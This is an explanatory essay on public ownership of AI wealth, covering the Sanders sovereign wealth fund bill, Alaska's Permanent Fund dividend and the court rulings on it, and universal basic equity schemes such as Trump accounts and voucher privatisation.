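This seems to me the most serious economic flaw in the bill, but Congress could fix it by letting the fund's share shrink when a company sold stock to independent investors at a fair price, and requiring matching shares only when the company issued stock below that price or to insiders. The fund's stake would slowly fall below 50%, but ordinary investors in a growing company accept the same dilution.

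### Who would control the fund

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to government control of computing in any form. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* also rejects the milder ideas of Donald Trump and Altman. It warns that whoever controlled the fund could use its votes to reward friends, punish critics or decide what AI models may say.

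Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the commission resembles the Federal Reserve, whose governors set interest rates without taking orders from the president. Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. However, the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). If the Court struck down this protection, a president could dismiss commissioners over their votes and would control half the votes in every large AI company. People who want the money shared therefore have a good reason to consider a fund without votes.

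The two professors also point out that the government can already pressure AI companies without owning shares. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. A law with published votes and rules on conflicts of interest might protect companies better than private dealings with whoever is in office. But the bill leaves all the government's existing powers in place, so companies would face those powers as well as the new law.

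### The administration, public opinion and the next Congress

Trump likes the idea of public stakes but wants companies to agree to them. In 2025 he ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft plans for a national wealth fund, and suggested that it might buy TikTok. His administration has since bought into more than twenty companies, including U.S. Steel and several rare-earth miners. In June 2026 he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which added that Anthropic was "sitting it out". Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred shares to cash payments. The shares could go into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

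Anthropic has supported the general idea of national funds with stakes in AI. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding income support with taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, with individual capital accounts as another option.

Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) claim in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". A left-wing senator, a Republican president and the head of OpenAI all favour some version of it, but they disagree about whether companies may refuse, how much they should give and who should vote the shares. Their support is also poor evidence of what voters think. Fortune (2026) describes Americans as increasingly disillusioned with AI and the technology companies' plans. That could increase support for a fund, but some people who distrust AI may not want their government to profit from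 it. A useful poll would have separate questions about 5% and 50% stakes, with and without voting rights, and would state that the payments depend on dividends.

By early December 2026, the Sanders bill had not become law, and no leading laboratory was publicly known to have given the government shares. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Roll Call wrote in June that it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump could veto a new version, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Many Democrats may also hesitate to take half the shares in the country's most valuable companies.

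A smaller, non-voting stake would be closer to what Trump and Altman have said they would accept. Congress could require one from every large developer, which would address the complaint about private deals and stop companies from leaving the cost to their rivals. A 5% stake would pay each American about $100 a year at current valuations if the companies paid large enough dividends.

OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 research projects that will share $1 million in grants from the company. One will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other ways of spreading capital. The researchers will report in 2027.

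## Whether a state can bind its successors to keep paying a dividend

If Congress created a fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid a dividend, a later Congress could cut or end the payments. People who could no longer earn a living would need the money for decades, and over that time even a small risk adds up. If each two-year Congress had a 5% chance of ending the dividend, the dividend would have a 46% chance of lasting thirty years.

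### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

Each legislature gets the same power from the constitution, so when two ordinary laws conflict, the newer one prevails. If Congress passed a dividend law in 2027 with a clause barring repeal before 2060, Congress could still repeal the whole law in 2029, including that clause, by the same procedure it had used to pass it. Without this rule, a party that won one election could set taxes and spending for people not yet born.

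A legislature can still make promises that later legislatures must pay for if they break them. The US government sold life insurance to soldiers during the First World War, and in 1933 Congress cancelled some of the policies to save money. The Supreme Court ruled the next year, in *Lynch v. United States*, that the policies were contracts and that Congress could not cancel the debts it owed under them. A dividend that people receive without signing or paying for anything is not a contract of this kind.

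Supporters of a dividend can choose among four levels of protection. Budget practice is the weakest, because it is a habit that ends when lawmakers pass a different budget. An ordinary law is a little stronger, because somebody usually has to propose changing it and the public may notice. A trust gives the assets to trustees, who must manage them for the beneficiaries. A constitutional rule is the strongest, because changing it usually takes a large majority of lawmakers and often a public vote.

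A trust protects the money only if the legislature can't rewrite the trustees' instructions. Ireland set up a pension reserve in 2001 under an independent commission, and the law forbade withdrawals before 2025. During the banking crisis in 2009, parliament changed the law so that the finance minister could tell the commission what to buy. By 2011 the minister had put €20.7 billion of the reserve into two failing banks. The state later recovered much of the money, but in 2014 parliament replaced the reserve with a fund for investing in the Irish economy. Congress could change the Sanders bill's ban on bailouts in the same way, by amending the law.

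Alaska's mental health trust survived a similar attempt. In 1956 Congress granted Alaska a million acres of land to support mental health services. The state legislature abolished the trust in 1978 and treated the land as ordinary state property. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that this broke the trust, and a 1994 settlement restored it with nearly a million acres and $200 million. But Congress had set that trust's terms, and a state legislature cannot overrule Congress. A national AI trust would have no higher legislature to protect it from Congress, so it would have to rely on the Constitution's protection of property.

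### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a public fund since 1982. *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017) traces the fund to a 1969 sale of oil leases, which brought in $900 million, three times the state's annual budget. The state soon spent all of it, and many Alaskans thought it had wasted the money.

In 1976 Alaska voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Permanent Fund. The state must put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and lease income into the fund, and may use the principal only for investments that earn income. Lawmakers can't spend the principal unless voters approve another amendment. The fund's earnings go to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and the amendment doesn't mention a dividend.

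The legislature created the dividend by ordinary law. Its first version, in 1980, paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down for treating newer residents unequally. Under the version that replaced it, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that equally among everyone eligible, including children. If *I* is the income in each year and *N* is the number of people, the dividend is

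$$d=\frac{0.5\times 0.21\times (I_1+I_2+I_3+I_4+I_5)}{N}.$$

If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive $3,500.

### The 2016 veto and *Wielechowski v. State*

Alaska's budget depended on oil, and oil prices began to collapse in 2014. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Overriding the veto would have taken three-quarters of the legislature's members, and lawmakers never held the vote. Each resident received $1,022.

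Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature commit the fund's earnings to dividends permanently. The money would then go to dividends every year without a budget vote, so the governor could not veto it.

The obstacle was a clause in Alaska's constitution that forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a particular purpose. Its drafters had considered such dedications "a fiscal evil" because they take control of spending away from later legislatures and governors. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund, not for earnings coming out. The court found no sign that lawmakers or voters in 1976 had understood it differently. Shortly before the vote, Governor Jay Hammond had written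 in a newspaper that the legislature would be able to spend the earnings on general purposes.

Lester (2025), in *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*, objects that the court was inconsistent. It claimed to follow the constitution's plain words, but it relied on the clause's history and earlier rulings to read "any state tax or license" as covering all state revenue. Oil royalties are not clearly a tax or a license. The court's reading still suits the clause's purpose, since a legislature free to dedicate royalties could have tied up much of an oil state's budget.

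The court concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." Walker had therefore halved it lawfully, although nobody had repealed the formula. The court had allowed much the same thing in 2006, when a governor vetoed money for bonuses that a statute required the state to pay to older residents. An ordinary law can thus be a weak guarantee, because it may specify what the state should pay without providing the money. The Sanders bill has the same weakness because it only authorizes payments.

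### The 5% rule and the dividend since 2016

In 2017 the legislature itself approved only about half of what the formula required. The next year it passed a law limiting withdrawals from the fund to 5.25% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, falling to 5% in 2021, as Petroleum News explained when the bill passed. Averaging keeps one bad year in the stock market from causing a sudden cut. But the money now pays for both dividends and public services, and the law doesn't specify how to divide it. The old dividend formula is still in statute, but lawmakers choose a different amount in the budget.

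Payments have varied widely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* and later announcements:

| Year | Payment per person | How the state set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2012 | $878 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Formula, then a veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Legislature |
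| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs | Legislature |

Alaska's 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Yet the fund grew to $91.9 billion by June 2026 and sent $3.8 billion to the state that year, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). About $600 million of this, or 16%, went to dividends. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed payments of roughly $3,900, which would have cost about $2.3 billion and left the state $1.7 billion less for everything else.

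The 5% limit is also an ordinary law. A simple majority can spend the fund's accumulated earnings, and the fund's trustees have supported a constitutional limit since 2003, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *SB 26 and Percent of Market Value Methodology*. Lawmakers can lower the limit just as easily. In March 2026 a committee of the Alaska Legislature introduced *Senate Bill No. 274*, which would reduce it in steps to 4.5% by 2033. At the fund's recent average value, the full reduction would take about $380 million a year out of the budget, more than 60% of what the 2025 dividends cost.

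Even the constitution protects only the principal's dollar amount, not its purchasing power. A statute calls for lawmakers to top up the principal for inflation, but they made no transfer for this in either of the last two financial years, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Without top-ups, 3% inflation would reduce the principal's purchasing power by about a quarter in ten years.

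### What voters defended

Hammond wanted dividends to create a "militant ring" of recipients who would punish any politician who tried to spend the money on something else, because he didn't expect the law alone to protect the fund. For a long time this seemed to work. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings for the budget after paying dividends in full, and 83% said no. The Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016), written a week after Walker's veto, notes that Hammond's prediction had held for 34 years.

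Voters still cared about the dividend by then. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) reports on telephone interviews with 1,004 voters the following spring. Asked how to pay for public services, 58% preferred a state sales or income tax and 27% preferred using the Permanent Fund. In another question, 84% agreed that residents own the fund and are entitled to equal shares of its earnings. The survey was commissioned by the Economic Security Project, which supports research on cash payments. Other polls were less favourable to the dividend. By a margin of 15 points, members of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, supported capping it to help balance the budget.

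People may also support a tax in an interview and oppose it when a bill would make them pay. In 2017 Alaska's House passed an income tax that would have raised about $700 million, nearly enough to pay for that year's dividends, but the Senate rejected it. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful. Marks writes that many Alaskans saw the new tax as a way of paying themselves with their own money.

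The dividend then dominated the 2018 election for governor. According to the Watson Institute's *What if we just give people money?*, Dunleavy's promise of $6,700 to each voter turned the race into a vote on the size of the cheque. Walker withdrew in October, though his lieutenant governor had just resigned over unrelated misconduct, and Dunleavy won. *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2022) estimates that a 10% increase in the dividend, about $180, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points.

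But Dunleavy could not restore the old dividend. Alaska's governor can reduce an amount the legislature has approved but can't increase it. Voters who want larger payments therefore need a majority in both houses, while a governor can cut payments alone. Reversing that cut takes three-quarters of the legislature. Legislators also answer to people who want schools, roads and low taxes, and most of those people receive the dividend too.

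Voters have so far protected the dividend's existence much better than its size. Alaska has paid it every year since 1982, even when the state was deep in deficit, but sometimes by drawing down other savings. In 2017 the state had a budget of $4.3 billion and revenue of only $1.2 billion. It covered the gap from a separate emergency reserve, which Marks expected to be nearly empty by the end of 2018. Marks thought arguments over the dividend had delayed a lasting solution while the reserve ran down.

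Recipients can also threaten the fund by voting for larger dividends. Dunleavy's promise would have cost about $4 billion, almost as much as the state's 2017 budget. A voter who plans to leave Alaska in five years has little reason to preserve the fund for future residents.

### Norway's fund

Norway has built a much larger oil fund than Alaska's without paying anyone a personal dividend. By 2017 it was worth nearly a trillion dollars, more than twice as much per resident as Alaska's. The money goes into the state budget, which pays for services such as health care and education. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that spending from the fund should, over time, match its expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

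The guideline is a political agreement that parliament could abandon with a simple majority, so it is legally weaker than Alaska's dividend law. It has lasted partly because Norway needed the money less. Norway kept its income tax and value-added tax when oil revenue arrived, so it could afford to save all its income from oil and gas, whereas Alaska came to rely on oil for nearly 90% of its budget.

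Marks concludes that a fund can do well without dividend recipients to defend it. He estimates that if Alaska had kept the $21 billion it had paid in dividends by 2016, the fund would have been worth $135 billion instead of $55 billion. Withdrawing 5% a year would then have provided $6.75 billion, more than the state budget. But the estimate holds only if politicians would have left the extra money alone, which Hammond doubted. Norway's record shows that a state can resist spending such money, but it doesn't show that Alaska would have.

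The comparison is discouraging for a country whose workers lose most of their income to AI. Its income tax would raise much less just when more people needed help. Unless it taxed capital heavily, its government would have to use the same fund to pay for both public services and dividends, as Alaska's government does now.

### *Flemming v. Nestor*

Americans who had planned their lives around an AI dividend would probably ask the courts to stop Congress from cutting it. The main precedent against them concerns Ephram Nestor, who moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and qualified for a Social Security pension in 1955. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. Nestor argued that the pension was already his property.

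In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that workers do not have "accrued property rights" in their future Social Security pensions. The majority distinguished Social Security from a private annuity, in which a person's payments buy a contractual right to later income. Workers pay Social Security taxes, but their pensions depend on their earnings records, not on how much tax they paid. The majority also reasoned that the system had to last indefinitely in an economy its designers could not predict, and that property rights in future pensions would prevent Congress from adjusting it. Congress had also reserved the power, in the original law, to change or repeal any part of it.

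The ruling left recipients some protection. Congress may not cut off benefits through a "patently arbitrary" distinction that has no rational justification, but courts seldom find that a law fails this test. In Nestor's case, the Court accepted as sufficient reason that pensions spent abroad would not support the American economy, whether or not Congress had that reason in mind.

Someone who received an AI dividend would have a weaker claim than Nestor, who had paid into Social Security while working. A court would probably allow Congress to halve everyone's payment to reduce a deficit, or to stop paying people who moved abroad. Calling the recipients "owners" of the fund would change little if the law gave them only a yearly payment. Congress could also reserve the right to amend the programme, as it did with Social Security.

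Flemming v. Nestor is much less of an obstacle if people receive property instead of an expectation of payment. The Court distinguished Nestor's pension from an annuity because an annuity is a contractual right. Shares that citizens hold in their own names would be property in the ordinary sense, though Congress could still tax them.

Social Security has survived for more than ninety years despite weak legal protection. Congress has reduced some future benefits, notably by raising the retirement age in 1983, but has never come close to ending the programme. Its political protection is strong because tens of millions of older voters depend on it for a large part of their income.

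### Entrenchment or voters

Writing a dividend into the constitution would solve the legal problems in both *Wielechowski* and *Flemming*. A governor could not veto the money, and residents could sue if the state withheld it. This is very hard at the national level. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and then approval by 38 states, and the most recent amendment took effect in 1992.

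Alaska's amendment protects the fund's assets but doesn't require the state to pay anyone a dividend. Guaranteeing a fixed sum would also be a mistake, because the state might be unable to pay it. A promise of $4,000 a year to 600,000 people would cost $2.4 billion, which the state could afford when the fund can release $3.8 billion but not when it can release only $2 billion. A guaranteed fraction would be safer. If the constitution reserved a quarter of each year's withdrawal for equal dividends, Alaskans would receive nearly $1,600 each from $3.8 billion and about $830 from $2 billion. The legislature could still reduce the dividend by withdrawing less, but it would have a strong reason not to, since it would also have less to spend on everything else.

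Relying on voters to protect a dividend requires no amendment, and lets people change the terms if the drafters got them wrong. But voters defend a payment only if it matters to them. At current share prices, the $100 or so a year that each American might get from a 5% donation of AI companies' shares would decide hardly anyone's vote, and the Sanders bill would at best pay about as much as an Alaskan gets now. Even in Alaska, relying on voters has secured a yearly cheque, but its size has not been stable. Most recipients of a worldwide dividend could not vote in the country that paid it, so they would need legal protection from the start.

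An amendment is easiest to pass before the fund is worth much, because no other programme yet depends on the money. Recipients become powerful only later, once they rely on large payments. By then the government may rely on the fund too. Alaska's government gets about two-thirds of its general revenue from its fund.

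## Universal basic equity, in which each citizen holds the shares

Universal basic equity, also called universal basic capital, would give people shares in companies, and the companies would pay them dividends directly. People who receive a yearly dividend from a state fund, by contrast, depend on lawmakers to keep approving it. Supporters of universal basic equity hope that a government would find it harder to take shares from millions of owners than to cut a payment.

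### Title, votes and the right to sell

A basic income, a state fund and universal basic equity could all pay people the same amount, but they differ in who legally owns the shares, who votes them and who may sell them. Under a basic income, private shareholders keep all of these rights, and the state taxes them and sends everyone cash. A state fund like the one in the Sanders bill owns and votes the shares itself. Under universal basic equity, each citizen owns shares and can vote them unless they are non-voting. Designers disagree about whether citizens should also be free to sell.

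The 5% stake would bring each American $290 in a windfall year, whether a state fund held the shares or citizens held them directly.

Universal basic equity differs from other schemes in how much control it gives citizens over capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), by Trammell and Ho of the research group Epoch AI, ranks the schemes by this control. Philanthropy is at the bottom, followed in rising order by basic income, state funds and universal basic capital. At the top is a deliberately extreme idea, in which citizens own particular machines and can switch them off, much as workers can go on strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this could be very dangerous and use it mainly to illustrate what full control would mean.

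One reason to rank shares above a basic income is that a company can move abroad to escape a government's taxes but still owes its shareholders their dividends. It is less clear whether individual ownership is better than a state fund. A fund with 10% of a company's votes can demand a meeting with the chief executive, while 340 million people with a few votes each may not read the ballots. Trammell and Ho accept that an active, democratically run fund might give citizens more say over what companies do.

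They also ask why the state should hand out capital rather than cash that people could use to buy shares. One possible reason is that people used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that some investments, such as stakes in private companies, are open only to large investors, so the state can buy them more cheaply. They also suggest that concentrated ownership could harm everyone, because the richest owners might use armies of machines to gain political power. If so, each person who keeps some capital protects their neighbours as well as themselves, but has too little reason to keep it.

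### Altman, Berggruen and Gardels, and Santens

Sam Altman's 2.5% share tax was part of his 2021 plan for an American Equity Fund, which would also collect 2.5% of the value of private land each year in cash. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion. If the taxes applied to all of this property, each of 250 million adults could receive $5,000 in shares and $3,000 in cash every year. They could spend or sell what they received, but they could not sell or borrow against future payments.

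Each year's new shares would dilute those that citizens received earlier, so citizens' holdings would be less valuable than they look. But issuing new shares would also provide for people who reach adulthood later, without anyone having to give shares back.

The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the editor Nathan Gardels would give everyone an investment account in a common fund. Their *Universal Basic Capital* cites Australia's compulsory pension accounts, which hold nearly $4.2 trillion. But employers pay into those accounts for their workers, so these contributions would stop if AI took the jobs. They acknowledge this problem and also note that half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, so the government would have to make the first deposits.

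One proposed source of funding is a tax on companies that profit from people's data, which the companies might pay in shares. A study for California estimated that a 1% tax on revenue from that data would raise $434 million a year, based on 2021 figures. That is about $11 for each Californian, although the spread of AI since then would increase the amount. Another proposal is an interest-free government loan of $1,000 to each newborn. If the money earned 6% a year, it would grow to about $2,850 by the child's 18th birthday, leaving about $1,850 after the loan was repaid.

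In *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*, the basic income campaigner Scott Santens proposes a tax paid in shares, but he doesn't want people to hold the shares. Every company with more than $100 million in revenue or market value would issue new shares worth 1.5% of its value to a public fund each year. The fund would sell 1/250 of them on each trading day and pay out the proceeds the following year. Santens expects the tax to raise $1.44 trillion a year, or about $365 a month for every citizen and permanent resident.

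Existing shareholders bear the cost, wherever they live. Someone with $292,000 in shares would lose about $4,380 a year through dilution and receive $4,380 in payments, so people with less would gain. The government would never build up large stakes in companies it regulates.

Under the tax, the people who bought the new shares would become the shareholders, and most of them would already have savings. Santens writes that the tax would make every American a shareholder, but the public would receive cash, for as long as Congress kept requiring new shares. The scheme is therefore a basic income funded by an unusual tax.

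### Trump accounts

The United States already has something close to universal basic equity for children. Every American child under 18 with a Social Security number now has an investment account called a "Trump account". The government opened 60 million of these accounts on 1 October 2026, and parents had already set up about 10 million, according to Greene (2026), *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts*.

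Many of the accounts are empty, however. The Treasury gives $1,000 only to citizens born from 2025 to 2028 (IRS, *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts*), and only after a parent claims the account (*Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts*, 2026). By early October the accounts held about $4.5 billion in deposits, an average of $64 per child. The government had supplied $1.3 billion of this, donors $2.6 billion, and families and friends more than $600 million. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that family contributions had passed $1 billion by the end of November.

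Relatives, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, according to Evans Legal. If a family added that much for 18 years and earned 6% a year, its child would have about $155,000. A child whose family could add nothing would have about $2,850 from the government's $1,000, or nothing if born too early to qualify for it. Although everyone has an account, the accounts could make ownership among young adults more unequal.

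Donors have tried to fill some of the gap. The computer maker Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, pledged $6.25 billion to give 25 million children about $250 each, according to PLANADVISER's *IRS, Treasury Explain How to Open Trump Accounts*. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large gift (Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026)).

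The money normally goes into funds that track a broad index of American companies. The law excludes any index limited to one industry, as the Treasury notes in the Federal Register, so parents can't choose a fund that holds only AI companies. This protects children from a collapse in AI shares, but it also limits their stake in AI to AI companies' weight in the stock market.

Since 30 September donors have also been able to put shares of a single listed company into the accounts, if they go through a charity and the Treasury approves. The first big pledge of this kind came from Gwynne Shotwell, the president of the rocket company SpaceX, and her husband, who promised one share to each of more than two million children in lower-income areas (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). In October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, promised a share to "every kid in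 America". In November SpaceX and Musk each pledged one share for every "active" account (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). If "active" means that parents have claimed the account, millions of children could miss out.

SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI, so this would give children a direct stake in an AI company. At October's price of about $146 a share, the two shares would be worth about $292. If all 70 million children received two shares, they would hold 140 million, compared with the 6.42 billion that Musk held in June.

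The families can't refuse donated shares, and they generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) quotes the Treasury's hope that families will feel "a stake in the fate of the corporation". The rule also reassures donors that millions of recipients won't sell at once and push down the price. But a family whose only investment is one company's stock has good reason to sell some of it, and a deteriorating balance sheet isn't grounds for an early sale. Jane Ditelberg, a tax specialist quoted in the article, thinks someone could challenge the rule in court, because Congress required the accounts to invest in index funds.

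The table compares the schemes on the three rights:

| Scheme | Who holds title | Who votes | Who may sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private shareholders | Private shareholders | Private shareholders |
| State fund | The state or its fund | Officials | Officials, if the law allows it |
| Altman's fund | Each adult, after the yearly distribution | Each adult, if the shares carry votes | Each adult, but not in advance |
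| Santens's share tax | The public fund briefly, then whoever buys | Mainly the buyers | The fund must sell everything |
| Trump accounts | A trustee or fund on the child's behalf | Mostly the managers of index funds | Parents can switch funds, but nobody can normally withdraw money before 18 |

### Spreading ownership before incomes diverge

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI criticise both basic income and the Windfall Clause. They argue that a promise to redistribute income later is unreliable because the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid paying by the time anyone needs the money. Governments also listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes, and would have less reason to listen if the revenue came from machines.

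Huang and Manning recommend "predistribution", which means spreading the sources of income before incomes diverge. Their main historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and loans for houses and businesses. Many veterans' families built wealth they could pass on. Huang and Manning would distribute skills, computing power and internet access along with shares, since a person in a poor country may gain more from being able to use AI than from a few dollars of stock. They also accept that a basic income could serve the same purpose if it started early enough for people to invest it.

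Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives a more mechanical argument for early ownership. If AI does all the work, nobody can become rich by working or founding a company. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, everyone's capital grows at the same rate, and each person's share of total wealth stays roughly what it was when human work lost its value.

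The poorer half of American households hold about 2% of the country's wealth. On this argument, they would still hold about that share after the economy had grown a hundredfold. If everyone first gave up a tenth of their wealth to be divided equally, the poorer half would hold 6.8% (nine-tenths of their 2%, plus half of the shared tenth). This single transfer would more than triple their share permanently, provided they never sold or spent a larger fraction of their wealth than others did. But the poor would have to live off their capital, while the rich could reinvest nearly all of theirs, so the gap would probably widen again.

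Early shares are not a bargain in themselves, and a government that waited could still take the same fraction of each company by taxing it in shares. The case for acting early is therefore political and depends on whether people who receive shares now could keep them.

### Whether shares are harder to take back

As *Flemming v. Nestor* implies, the law gives more protection to shares that people own than to benefits they expect. Lawmakers can also let a benefit shrink by failing to raise it, but they can't take shares without a visible act.

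Britain's Child Trust Fund gives some evidence that this difference matters. The government put money into an account for each newborn. To save money, it ended the scheme in 2011, but it left the 6.3 million existing accounts alone. Berggruen and Gardels report that by April 2023 they were worth £9 billion, of which the government had contributed only £2 billion. Ownership protected these accounts, but children born after the scheme ended received nothing.

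Poland's experience is less reassuring. Its workers had to pay part of their pension contributions into privately managed accounts. In 2014 the government moved 51.5% of the accounts' assets to the state pension system and gave savers credits towards a future state pension. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld most of the reform the next year, reasoning that compulsory contributions were public money. In 2010 Hungary had threatened savers in private pension funds with the loss of future state pension rights if they stayed, and about 97% left. An account in someone's own name may therefore be less secure than it looks if the state created it, funded it and decided when the owner could use it.

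The company can also reduce the value of the shares without taking any away. Suppose citizens hold 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and it doubles the number of shares by selling new ones to its founders at a tenth of the market price. The company is now worth $1.1 trillion, but the citizens hold only 5% of it. Their stake has fallen from $100 billion to $55 billion, a loss of about $130 for each of 340 million Americans. The sale would probably breach the directors' duties, but hardly anyone would sue over $130. A state fund that held all the citizens' shares would lose the whole $45 billion, so it would have a strong reason to sue and enough money to do it.

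Directors can also keep profits in the company instead of paying dividends. Shareholders who can sell don't mind much, because the retained profit raises the share price and they can sell a few shares when they need cash, but citizens who can't sell would have to wait for a dividend.

Taxes are a further risk, because a legislature that couldn't take the shares could still tax their dividends at 80%. Citizens would be safest holding the same ordinary shares as founders and pension funds, since a tax on those dividends would also hit people with the money to oppose it. A special class of citizens' shares or type of account would be much easier to single out for taxation.

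### What happens when people can sell

Suppose each citizen receives shares worth $1,000 that pay $10 a year. Someone behind on the rent would have good reason to sell them. If most poor people did the same, the shares would end up with people who had money to spare, and the sellers would have none left when AI made them valuable. Growiec and colleagues would ban sales for this reason. But an owner who can't borrow against the shares, or sell them even when the company is badly run, has little more than a stream of payments, which a court might regard as a state benefit rather than property.

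Russia allowed people to sell almost immediately. In October 1992 it began offering every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles, and more than 140 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares in state companies, place it in an investment fund or sell it. Vouchers mostly traded for between $5 and $20, although Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, had said each would be worth two Volga cars.

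Many Russians sold at those prices because they needed money and inflation was destroying their savings. Others gave their vouchers to funds that later disappeared. Workers and managers could buy large blocks of shares in their own companies on favourable terms, and managers often bought the workers' shares afterwards. Voucher sales only partly explain why Russian wealth became so concentrated, because some of the largest fortunes came from separate auctions in 1995, in which the state let a few bankers acquire major oil and metal companies cheaply.

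Czechoslovakia's vouchers cost 1,035 crowns, roughly a week's wages, and let adults bid for shares in state companies. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round in 1992, many because investment funds had promised them quick profits. The Harvard funds, founded by Viktor Kožený and unconnected to the university, promised to pay at least ten times the vouchers' price after a year and a day. Citizens placed around 70% of their voucher points with investment funds.

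They then owned shares in the funds, but the managers controlled the companies. Some managers sold company assets cheaply to businesses of their own, which Czechs called "tunnelling". Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him of fraud in his absence. A ban on selling would not have prevented this, because many of the victims still held their shares. They needed a regulator and someone with enough votes to challenge the managers. American index funds operate under much stricter rules, but they too would leave most of the voting to a few companies.

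### Alaska Native corporations

In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by granting about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, mostly to new corporations that they would own. Each of roughly 80,000 people received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received shares in a village corporation. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years, and creditors could not seize them.

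As the end of the ban approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and, with them, the land. Congress changed the law in 1988 so that the ban would continue at each corporation unless its shareholders voted to lift it. No regional corporation is known to have lifted it. Native people have therefore kept control of these corporations for more than fifty years, which neither voucher scheme achieved for citizens.

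The shares have paid very unequal amounts. In 2000 Cook Inlet Region, the corporation for the area around Anchorage, distributed $500 a share after a successful investment in telecommunications, so someone with 100 shares received $50,000. Bering Straits, another regional corporation, went bankrupt in 1986. The settlement limits these differences by requiring the regional corporations to share 70% of their income from timber and minerals. Giving each citizen shares in a single AI company would carry the same risk, so shares in a broad index would be safer.

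Share ownership also became less equal over time. People born after the settlement received no shares unless a relative left or gave them some, and an only child might inherit 100 shares while each of five siblings inherited 20. Several corporations have since voted to issue shares to younger people, although this meant smaller dividends for existing shareholders.

Letting shareholders vote on the ban partly solves the dilemma over selling. The ban looks less like a condition attached to a benefit if the owners can remove it, and no individual has to choose between paying the rent and keeping the shares. But Alaska Natives had a strong reason to keep the ban, because the corporations hold their ancestral land. Millions of strangers who own an index fund might vote to lift a ban in the first recession.

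Other designs keep a citizen's stake from depending on one decision. The state could let people sell each year's dividend but not the share itself, or take the share back at death and give it to a newborn. The economist Yanis Varoufakis goes further in *A Tax on Robots* (2024), proposing that large technology companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay the dividends equally to all citizens. Citizens would hold no shares themselves, so poverty couldn't push anyone to sell, and children would qualify without anyone issuing new shares. But citizens would again depend on whoever wrote the trust's rules.

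### Mongolia's coal shares

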